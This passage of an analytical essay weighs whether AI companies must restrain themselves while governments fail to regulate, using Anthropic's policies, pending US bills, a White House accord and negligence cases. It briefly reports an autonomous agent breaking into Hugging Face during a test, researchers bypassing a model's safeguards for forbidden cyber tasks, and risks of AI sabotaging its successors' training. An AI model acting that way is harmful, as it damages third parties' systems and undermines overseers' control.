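# Government inaction as a reason for AI companies to restrain themselves

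## The question and the argument, step by step

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked the US Congress for binding limits on the development of artificial intelligence. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is a leading AI developer and competes with OpenAI and Google. Amodei made the request in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also described milder limits that Anthropic was placing on itself. He wanted the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will wait 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*.

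Several leading AI companies now say that their technology needs rules that legislatures have not passed. What does such a company owe to everyone else in the meantime? One view is that it must restrain itself until the law arrives. Another is that it need only obey existing law and press for new law. Self-restraint here means that a company chooses to forgo something profitable and lawful, or to add costly safeguards, to reduce risk to others. Government inaction means the absence of binding rules on a risk, whether from delay, deadlock, refusal or a decision to hand the task to companies.

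A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Training is the computation that produces a model. During training, software adjusts the model's many internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. The first large stage of training is called pretraining. Release means making a model available to people outside the company. Recursive self-improvement is AI building its own more capable successors with little or no human involvement. Amodei wrote that models cannot do this yet but could soon, and he proposed the waiting periods as a way to slow it.

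### The argument for self-restraint

The case for holding back has five premises.

1. Developing frontier models puts people outside the company at risk of serious harm.
2. Preventing harm of this kind is normally the state's task.
3. The state has not done it.
4. The company can reduce the risk itself.
5. When the state leaves such a task undone and the company can do it, the task falls to the company.

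If all five hold, the company must restrain itself until binding rules arrive. A further premise often strengthens the case:

6. The company itself says that a binding rule is needed.

The companies largely grant that the risk is serious. Amodei's essay lists cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over a model. Anthropic's published policy on catastrophic risk, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026), covers AI systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical or biological weapons, and systems that could sabotage the training of their successors. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), argues that Anthropic has understated the danger. Readers who believe the risks are small will see no reason to accept the rest of the argument, but a company that has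 published these warnings can't reject it on that ground.

The second premise draws on a comparison with older industries. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa su próximo modelo* reports that Amodei wants compliance to be mandatory, as it is in aviation and medicines, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. But "normally the state's task" need not mean the state's task alone. In an earlier essay, quoted by Lawfare, Amodei expected "a mix of voluntary actions taken by companies" and government measures that bind everyone. To the extent that this is right, companies were responsible for part of the work from the beginning, and the argument for that part does not depend on the state failing to act.

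Whether government has failed to act depends on the risk. Federal legislation has largely stalled, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, although Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. But California and New York already require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. A government can require disclosure and still leave the pace of training entirely to the companies.

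The fourth premise is ambiguous, because "the risk" can mean the risk from the company's own models or the total risk from everyone's. Even on the narrower reading, the premise is true of some measures and false of others. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its RSP in February, it said it had put one tier of safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost. That tier, ASL-3, includes automatic filters that block material useful for chemical and biological weapons. The announcement also cites a report from the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights from theft. RAND judged its highest security standard "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

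The argument depends most on the fifth premise, which the first four do not establish. Suppose someone is drowning and no lifeguard is on duty. Many people would say that a strong swimmer on the beach now has to help, and the premise follows the same pattern. But an AI company, unlike the bystander, is creating the hazard, so it may have a duty not to endanger others whether or not governments act. In that case, government inaction would explain why the company's conduct matters so much, but it would not be the source of the duty.

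The evidence for the sixth premise is not in doubt. In another 2026 essay Amodei wrote that the risks "are clearly here" and that it was time to go beyond transparency rules to binding regulation. Anthropic therefore can't offer the excuse that it did not know or did not agree that the activity needed limits, but it is less clear that the statement creates any new obligation.

### The opposite argument

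The same government inaction can support the contrary conclusion.

- (a) No rule binds the company's rivals.
- (b) The danger to the public depends on what all developers do, taken together.
- (c) A company that holds back alone therefore reduces the danger very little, and may increase it if less careful rivals take the lead.
- (d) A rule for everyone would reduce it.
- (e) So the company's duty is to obey existing law and press for new law.

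Anthropic made most of this argument itself when it rewrote the RSP. In earlier versions, it had committed to keeping the risk from its own models at an acceptable level. In the current version, it argues that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In its February announcement, Anthropic listed an anti-regulatory political climate among the reasons for the change, along with the difficulty of measuring dangerous capabilities and the cost of the strictest safeguards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was blunter in a TIME interview quoted by Futurism, saying that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone".

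The argument is convenient for a company, but that doesn't make it wrong. People with no stake in Anthropic's profits share its preference for law. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who wants to ban superintelligent AI, answered Amodei's proposals with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough to Stop Danger of Superintelligence*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants society to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. Neither critic excuses the companies from taking care in the meantime.

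The weak point is the move from (c) to (e). The claim that restraint achieves little is a forecast about how rivals will behave, and even if it is correct, restraint still achieves something. The duty in (e) may also be demanding. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the AI governance institute GovAI, Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real but conclude that Anthropic should, by its own logic, be pushing harder for strong regulation than it was in early 2026, though they acknowledge that the politics were difficult. A company can also both hold back and lobby, as Anthropic was doing by November, so the two arguments conflict only over whether lobbying and obedience are enough.

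Much of the disagreement comes from the ambiguity in "the risk". If the company's duty is to avoid endangering people by its own conduct, the risk from its own models matters, and restraint can reduce that risk whatever rivals do. If the duty is to make the world safer overall, the total risk matters, and a careful company has to consider who will take its place.

### May, has good reason to, must

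Participants in the debate often fail to distinguish three conclusions of different strength. The first is that a company *may* restrain itself, meaning that it wrongs nobody by doing so, including its shareholders, its customers and the public. The second is that it *has good reason to*, meaning that something real counts in favour of restraint, though cost or the behaviour of rivals could outweigh it. The third is that it *must*, meaning that it has a duty to restrain itself. Carrying on would then be wrong even if restraint were expensive, and those exposed to the risk could fairly complain.

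The RSP contains wording at each strength. Its commitments leave Anthropic free to refrain from training or deploying a model in other circumstances. The company "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where the policy does not require it. In certain defined situations, it "will delay" development and deployment. This last commitment is a promise, and a promise can create an obligation where none existed, so it does not settle whether the company owed the public a delay before promising one.

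Confusing the three produces bad arguments on both sides. A critic who shows that a pause would make the public safer has given a good reason to pause, but has not yet shown that the company acts wrongly by continuing. A company may still have a reason to pause even if it shows that nobody can demand that it pause alone. Taken literally, Kaplan's remark implies the stronger claim that there is little reason to stop at all, because stopping would help no one.

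Amodei comes closest to accepting a "must" when he writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would find this out. The objection is fair, because outsiders can hardly hold the company to a duty that begins only when the company changes its own mind.

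### What a company can hold back, and on what terms

AI companies can restrain themselves at four points, which differ in how much a company gives up and which risks they address. The earliest is training. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman report that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

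A company can instead train a model and not release it. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse by customers, but staff can still use it, thieves can try to copy it, and it can help build its successors. According to the RSP, the near-term risk of sabotage by AI systems will probably come mostly from systems used heavily inside AI companies, and withholding release does not reduce that risk.

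A third possibility is to forbid certain uses of an otherwise available model. The obvious examples are restrictions on customers, such as a ban on weapons work. The 14-day waiting period is a less obvious example because it restricts what Anthropic may do with its own model.

Finally, a company can insist on safeguards, which makes its work more expensive but doesn't require it to stop any product or project. Because kinds of restraint differ in what they require, evidence about one may not be a good guide to another. For example, Anthropic found that it could afford biological-weapons filters on its own, but we can't infer from this whether it could afford to stop training for a year.

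It also matters whether a company's restraint depends on its rivals. Unilateral restraint applies whatever rivals do. In its RSP, Anthropic makes this kind of commitment when it says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Conditional restraint applies only if rivals do the same. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably dangerous model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it says it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay its own work until it can. Another promise depends on rivals' position rather than their conduct. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it says it will delay as needed for safety, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

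The effect of a conditional promise depends heavily on its starting point. Williams and Freund point out that the old RSP also had an escape clause, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not meet similar standards. The new policy instead starts with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic raises if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, because that uncertainty would have left the stricter safeguards in place under the old policy but leaves the weaker ones in place under the new. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether its conditions apply.

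Altman and Brockman propose coordinated restraint, in which several companies agree on shared standards so that a cautious developer does not fall behind for being cautious. They complain that OpenAI has been making consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. An agreement could remove step (a) of the opposite argument without legislation, if the parties kept to it. Diario TI notes that the proposal does not specify who would check compliance or what would happen after a breach.

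### How to test the premises

The premises need different kinds of evidence. Premise 3, that the state has left the task undone, depends partly on what governments have and have not done, which the next section covers. It also depends on what existing law requires when no AI statute applies, because a court may already be able to hold a careless developer liable. Premises 2 and 5, on whose task it is and when it passes to someone else, are questions for theories of how responsibility is divided between companies and states. Premise 6 raises the separate question of whether calling for a rule creates a duty to follow it before it is law.

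Premise 4 conflicts directly with step (c), so it matters a great deal whether one company's restraint achieves anything while rivals continue. It also matters whether voluntary restraint lasts without enforcement, because a company that abandons its limits under pressure reduces the risk only briefly. Steps (d) and (e) are affected by whether self-restraint speeds or delays legislation. If it makes a law less likely, the company may have to choose between the two duties. Those who doubt that companies have the authority to set limits that legislatures have not set could dispute the weakest of the three conclusions, that a company *may* restrain itself.

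## What governments have and have not done

American legislatures have done more to regulate what AI companies disclose than how fast they work. No American statute in force limits how fast a company may train its models or sets a level of danger at which work must stop. Rules are missing for different reasons, and the reason affects what a company may infer from their absence.

### The law in force

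The main American statute is California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow that framework, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including when a company breaks its own published limits. The law leaves much of the framework's content to the company, which may rewrite those limits if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

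Two other states have followed. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect in 2027. Mother Jones reports that Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that from 2028 will require outside audits of compliance with safety plans. In October California also created a process for validating AI auditors, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

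The EU's AI Act requires more than disclosure. Since August 2025, companies that put the most capable general-purpose models on the European market have had to evaluate them, assess and mitigate serious risks to the public, report incidents, and secure the models against theft. The act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine offenders up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. But these duties apply to models on the European market, so they may not cover a model that an American company uses only inside its own laboratory.

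Premise 3 is largely false for disclosure and incident reporting. A company that publishes its safety plan in California is obeying the law, so publishing it doesn't count as self-restraint. But most of what Amodei asked Congress to regulate is still unregulated, including the use of new models to build their successors.

### Delay

Sometimes a legislature is still working on a rule. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. They split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The House Science Committee approved its share in July, but none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process".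 House Speaker Mike Johnson said the same month that Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

When a government delays, it has not yet decided whether to limit an activity. A company's actions in the meantime can still settle part of the question, because some are hard to reverse. If thieves copy a model's weights, no later law will get them back. Delay therefore gives a company a stronger reason to hold off on irreversible steps than on those a law could later undo.

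The case is simpler when a law has passed but has not taken effect. Illinois has passed a law requiring large developers to use outside auditors, but has given them until 2028 to comply. A developer that waits until then breaks no rule, but it can hardly claim not to know what the public wants.

### Deadlock

In a deadlock, many legislators want a rule but cannot agree on which one. Two bills in the House of Representatives show how this happens.

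Obernolte and Trahan put their main safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July 2026. Its threshold for covering a model is 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training. Developers of covered models would have to publish basic facts about each model, plan for severe risks, disclose safety incidents, and open their practices to outside assessors licensed by a new under secretary of commerce. If a company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict its AI development. That power would fill much of the gap that the state laws leave.

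The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu of California and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas, is narrower. It would require companies to keep the ability to stop or shut down their systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If an operator offers a system to others, the system must also have earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

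Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began in an internal test with an unreleased model, and the bill might not have covered it, because the bill deals with systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during structured testing. Even if Congress passes the bill, a company will still have to decide for itself how carefully to run its experiments.

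Neither bill had received a committee vote by August. In late November the Kill Switch Act was still with the Homeland Security Committee, though Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress sits in January. As of 4 December there was no clear consensus on which ideas could become part of a final law, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

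Much of the dispute is about preemption, in which a federal law stops states from making their own rules on the same matter. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak. The industry wants one standard that a company can follow in all 50 states. Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association argued for this in a debate that Keith (2026) covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

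In November Trahan outlined a version that would override only weaker state laws and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto by President Trump.

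There is a good deal of common ground despite this disagreement. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena's audience in September that disclosure, transparency and outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. A company that adopts those measures early is therefore acting on more than its own theory of safety. There is no such agreement on whether to stop training. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and Johnson rejects any moratorium, so a company that pauses has to rely on its own judgment.

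### Refusal

California's legislature sent SB 1047 to the governor in 2024 after months of public argument. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to keep the ability to shut them down and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. The attorney general could have sued developers that did not comply.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences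 for bad actors.

An AI company can't treat Newsom's veto of SB 1047 as permission to do as it likes, because he endorsed the bill's purpose and signed SB 53 a year later. The omissions from SB 53 are more significant than the veto. The law kept the earlier bill's published safety plans but dropped its shutdown requirement and its duty of reasonable care. Since the state had considered stricter rules and chose milder ones, a company could fairly call that a public decision about how much the law should require.

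The refusal in Washington has been broader. In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws. Two months later the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill on safety plans and incident reporting. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In September 2026 Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. Johnson refused a moratorium, saying the United States would "lose our edge to China", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

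A government's considered refusal to act is a problem for the argument from inaction. If elected officials have weighed the danger against the benefits and decided that development should continue without new limits, the state has done its task, even if the company dislikes the result. Premise 3 then fails, and no responsibility passes to the company by default. The company would still have its separate duty not to endanger people.

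Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". An official who denies that a risk exists has not judged it acceptable, just as a patient who thinks an operation is harmless has not accepted its dangers. Anthropic has published detailed warnings about these risks, so it would be odd for it to rely on permission from someone who doesn't believe them. Johnson gave a better reason for the federal refusal, since he at least identified a drawback of restraint. But he too thought the industry's warnings were overstated, and he and Trump do not speak for the whole government. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choices. The election gave both houses of Congress to the other party.

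A government can also decline to compel restraint without disapproving of it. Johnson said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should." This supports the weakest of the three conclusions, that a company *may* restrain itself, but does not affect the other two.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, two years after Newsom's veto, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The leaders were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and representatives of Microsoft attended the meeting, but neither Amazon nor Microsoft signed.

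The signatories declared each company "responsible for developing its own technology safely" and said that it should earn the trust of its customers and the public. They set out four layers of control, which the Free Press Journal quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are meant to ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
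2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". They added that they were committed to the steps "regardless of whether this is required of companies".

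When a reporter asked whether the accord was binding, Trump answered, "I think it's morally binding", according to Common Dreams (2026). The accord has no penalties or means of enforcement, and it doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit noted in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps. President Biden had brokered similar voluntary commitments in 2023.

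The accord originally had no dates either. On 3 December the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed on deadlines with the six companies. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

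Johnson had already justified leaving the work to industry, saying in a CNN interview on 13 September that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write the rules than "the people who are pushing this frontier". Lieu replied that, by this reasoning, Congress could never pass laws on medicine, energy or airplanes. Common Dreams reported both remarks.

Lieu has the stronger argument, though Johnson has a point about knowledge. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, wrote in June that nobody he knew there had any experience of frontier AI, and he doubted that the administration could soon produce a good safety standard. (Ball later joined OpenAI.) But legislatures usually make up for what they don't know by paying for expertise, and the draft Great American AI Act would have given the Commerce Department's AI standards centre $300 million over three years. And while engineers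 may know best how likely a model is to help someone make a weapon, that does not qualify them to decide how much of that danger everyone else should accept.

For the six signatories, the accord partly replaces premise 5. They accepted the task of checking their models when the president gave it to them in a signed document, so nobody has to show that it fell to them because government neglected it. A signatory that hires no auditor can't use the lack of a statute as an excuse, because it accepted the task whether or not a law followed.

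The task the signatories accepted is narrow, however. The accord sets no level of risk at which a company must stop, and it contains no promise to delay training or release. It gives the public good grounds to demand working controls and an honest audit, but much weaker grounds to demand slower development. The government also remains responsible, even though the signatories agreed to share that responsibility.

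### Executive action on model releases

The administration praised self-policing in September, but in June it had compelled an AI company to restrict access to its models. On 2 June Trump ordered agencies to create a framework for companies to voluntarily share their most advanced models with the government before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

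The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform forbidden cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do the same things. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, and Mythos 5 went only to approved American organisations. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* criticises the private negotiation for leaving no clear guidance for the next company.

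By the end of June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also waiting for government approval, as Lee (2026) reported in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) likewise describes a de facto licensing system, in which companies need permission in practice although no statute requires it. The White House maintains that participation is voluntary. It had still not published the framework when Conner wrote in October. The legal scholar Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the June order relies on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

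The federal government has acted on frontier models. It withdrew two of them within hours, which is more than any of the pending bills has achieved. But it hasn't told companies which risks it will not tolerate. This matters for the opposite argument, which relies on companies obeying existing law. Obedience is a clear standard when the law is public, but a company can follow orders based on secret criteria and still learn very little about what the state considers safe.

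A company also cannot treat the government's silence about a model as approval. Outsiders do not know what the framework covers. The June order restricted who could use two finished models and left Anthropic to decide how to train the next one.

### The companies' part in the gap

Companies contributed to some of this inaction. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued in an August 2024 letter that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI. Anthropic first asked for amendments, including one narrowing the state's power to act before harm had occurred. After the legislature made many of the changes, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the following year.

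AI companies' spending on federal lobbying has grown quickly. OpenAI's reported spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Each spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta, a much larger company with many other interests in Washington, spent about $24 million in 2024. These totals do not indicate what the companies lobbied for, and Anthropic's includes lobbying in favour of regulation.

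Election spending is easier to interpret. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and other backers launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million in commitments. The group prefers a single national framework to separate state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own group to oppose state AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brockman's contributions were personal, and OpenAI could fairly say they were not company policy, but the public may find that distinction unconvincing when he also signs the White House accord for OpenAI.

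Nvidia's lobbying affected the gap less directly. After months of pressure from Huang, the administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had yet shipped. Competition with China is Johnson's main reason for refusing a moratorium. Nvidia could not decently cite that competition to resist limits on its own business while seeking to supply China.

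Intuitively, a company should not be able to point to the absence of a rule that it helped to prevent. Courts have long applied a similar "clean hands" principle, refusing fairness-based remedies to people who have acted wrongly in the same matter. But this objection applies fully only if the company's efforts made a difference and it opposed regulation as such. OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 may have changed nothing, since Newsom's stated objections were not the ones in the letter. The objection also has little force against a company that resists a badly drafted bill and supports a better one. On this test Anthropic does better than Meta, and OpenAI falls somewhere between them, since it opposed a state law in favor of a federal one that has not been passed.

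Even where both conditions hold, the principle rules out only one kind of excuse. A company that fought a rule covering the whole industry cannot complain that it is unfair to restrain itself while its rivals stay free, because it chose that situation. It can still forecast, as in step (c), that stopping alone would reduce the danger very little, and who defeated the bill does not affect whether that forecast is correct.

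## What existing law requires when no AI statute applies

The opposing argument is that a company need only obey existing law and press for new law. How much freedom this leaves the company depends on what existing law requires. In the United States, judges made much of the law on dangerous conduct case by case, and that law applies to AI companies even without an AI statute.

In an article on the White House accord, Lina Khan objects that AI executives talk as if they worked in a legal vacuum. Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection and competition agency, from 2021 to 2025, argues that product liability, negligence, consumer protection and criminal law already cover how they develop and deploy their models, and that executives can be personally liable. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took the same view of OpenAI in The San Francisco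 Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025), but he left the method to the company, saying, "We leave it to them for the how."

If Khan and Bonta are right, step (e) requires more than it seems to. But no official tells an AI company beforehand how much care is enough, so the company has to decide for itself, and a court may later disagree.

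### Negligence

Someone who sues for negligence has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the break-in of July 2026. It would first have to show that OpenAI owed a duty of care to a bystander to its test. Then it would have to show that OpenAI breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable company would have. To prove causation, it would have to show that the break-in would not have happened without the breach and was a foreseeable kind of result. Finally, it would have to show actual damage, and many courts don't award damages in negligence for purely financial losses.

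The last requirement limits what negligence law can do about catastrophic risk. Although the duty of care exists before an accident, a private claimant generally can't win damages for a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

This duty would apply to OpenAI even if Congress had passed AI statutes, unless one of them displaced it. Premise 5 is therefore unnecessary in cases of ordinary carelessness.

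An AI company might argue that it was as careful as its competitors. American courts considered this defense in a case about tugboats. In March 1928, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose* were towing coal barges north from Virginia when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Four other tugs had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, and three of their captains testified that they had received weather reports by radio. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had only their captains' personal radios, which did not work properly.

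No statute required tugs like the *T.J. Hooper* to carry radio receivers. The trial judge, Coxe (1931), in *The T.J. Hooper*, held the tug owner liable anyway, because the standard of seaworthiness was not "dependent on statutory enactment". He thought almost all coastal tugs already carried radios. On appeal, Judge Learned Hand (1932) disagreed, finding that only one company supplied its tugs with sets, but he reached the same result. He wrote that an industry could not set its own test, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

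Hand's remark was broader than the case required. Some tugs had radios and others did not, so the tug owner had no settled custom to rely on. Hand reasoned that in such a case a court can simply say the careful owners were right. This narrower point may be more useful for AI companies. Suppose a rival released a powerful model without filters like Anthropic's against biological and chemical weapons, and someone used it to make such a weapon. The victims' lawyers could cite Anthropic's filters as evidence that the precaution was available and affordable. One company's restraint can therefore raise the standard of care for the others, and step (c) omits this effect.

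The comparison is weaker for a pause in training. A radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and both tug captains said they would probably have taken shelter if they had heard the forecast. Nobody has comparable evidence about what a six-week delay in training would prevent.

Obeying a statute is not a complete defence to a negligence claim. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety statute as evidence of care, but a jury may still find that a reasonable company would have done more, unless the legislature meant the statute to replace such claims. A developer that publishes its safety framework, as California's SB 53 requires, may still have breached its duty of care.

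### Putting a number on care

Reasonable care does not mean every possible precaution. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision of the Second Circuit federal appeals court in New York, Hand proposed a way to decide which precautions reasonable care requires. The case concerned a barge, the *Anna C*, that broke loose in New York Harbor in January 1944 after men from a tug adjusted its mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker, and the tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the attendant had left 21 hours before the barge broke loose.

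Had the barge's owner been careless in leaving her unattended? Hand answered that an owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss if one happens (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for omitting a precaution if

B < P × L.

The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, in a crowded wartime harbour where tugs were constantly moving barges. It reduced the owner's compensation for the sinking by a third.

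Most precautions make an accident less likely without ruling it out, so the cost of a precaution is compared with how much it reduces the expected loss. In an example with invented numbers, delaying a model's release would cost a company $200 million and cut the chance of a $50 billion loss to the public from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The expected loss would fall from $500 million to $250 million. That $250 million reduction is more than the delay would cost, so the company would be obliged to delay. If the delay cost $300 million, the company would not be obliged to make it.

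Juries rarely do this calculation, and judges usually just ask them what a reasonable person would have done. But the formula describes the purpose of care fairly well, and it counts losses to strangers in full. It also shows where negligence law has trouble with frontier AI.

In the example, the delay is worth its cost only if it lowers the risk by at least 0.4 percentage points, and nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe that finely. Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, according to an October 2026 essay in Common Dreams. A court could not use that figure to work out how much delaying one model would lower the risk.

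The loss may also be larger than the company can pay. Suppose the company in the example has only $20 billion. If it does not delay, it faces an extra 0.5 per cent chance of losing all of it, an expected cost of $100 million. Delaying costs $200 million. The company still breaches its duty by going ahead, but on average it saves money. No sum would be adequate compensation for large-scale loss of human life, and the worst outcomes might leave no court to award damages.

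Finally, victims may not be able to prove that the company's model caused their losses. A criminal who uses the model to plan an attack may also have used textbooks, search engines and a rival's model. If the company could pay in full but victims could prove causation for only half of the losses, its expected liability would fall from $250 million to $125 million, again less than the cost of the delay. A company that considers only its expected liability will therefore take less care than the law requires.

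### The state suits of 2026

State attorneys general can act earlier than private victims. Consumer protection laws let them sue over unfair or deceptive practices, and public nuisance law lets them ask a court to stop conduct that endangers a community. Between June and November 2026, ten states sued OpenAI on such grounds.

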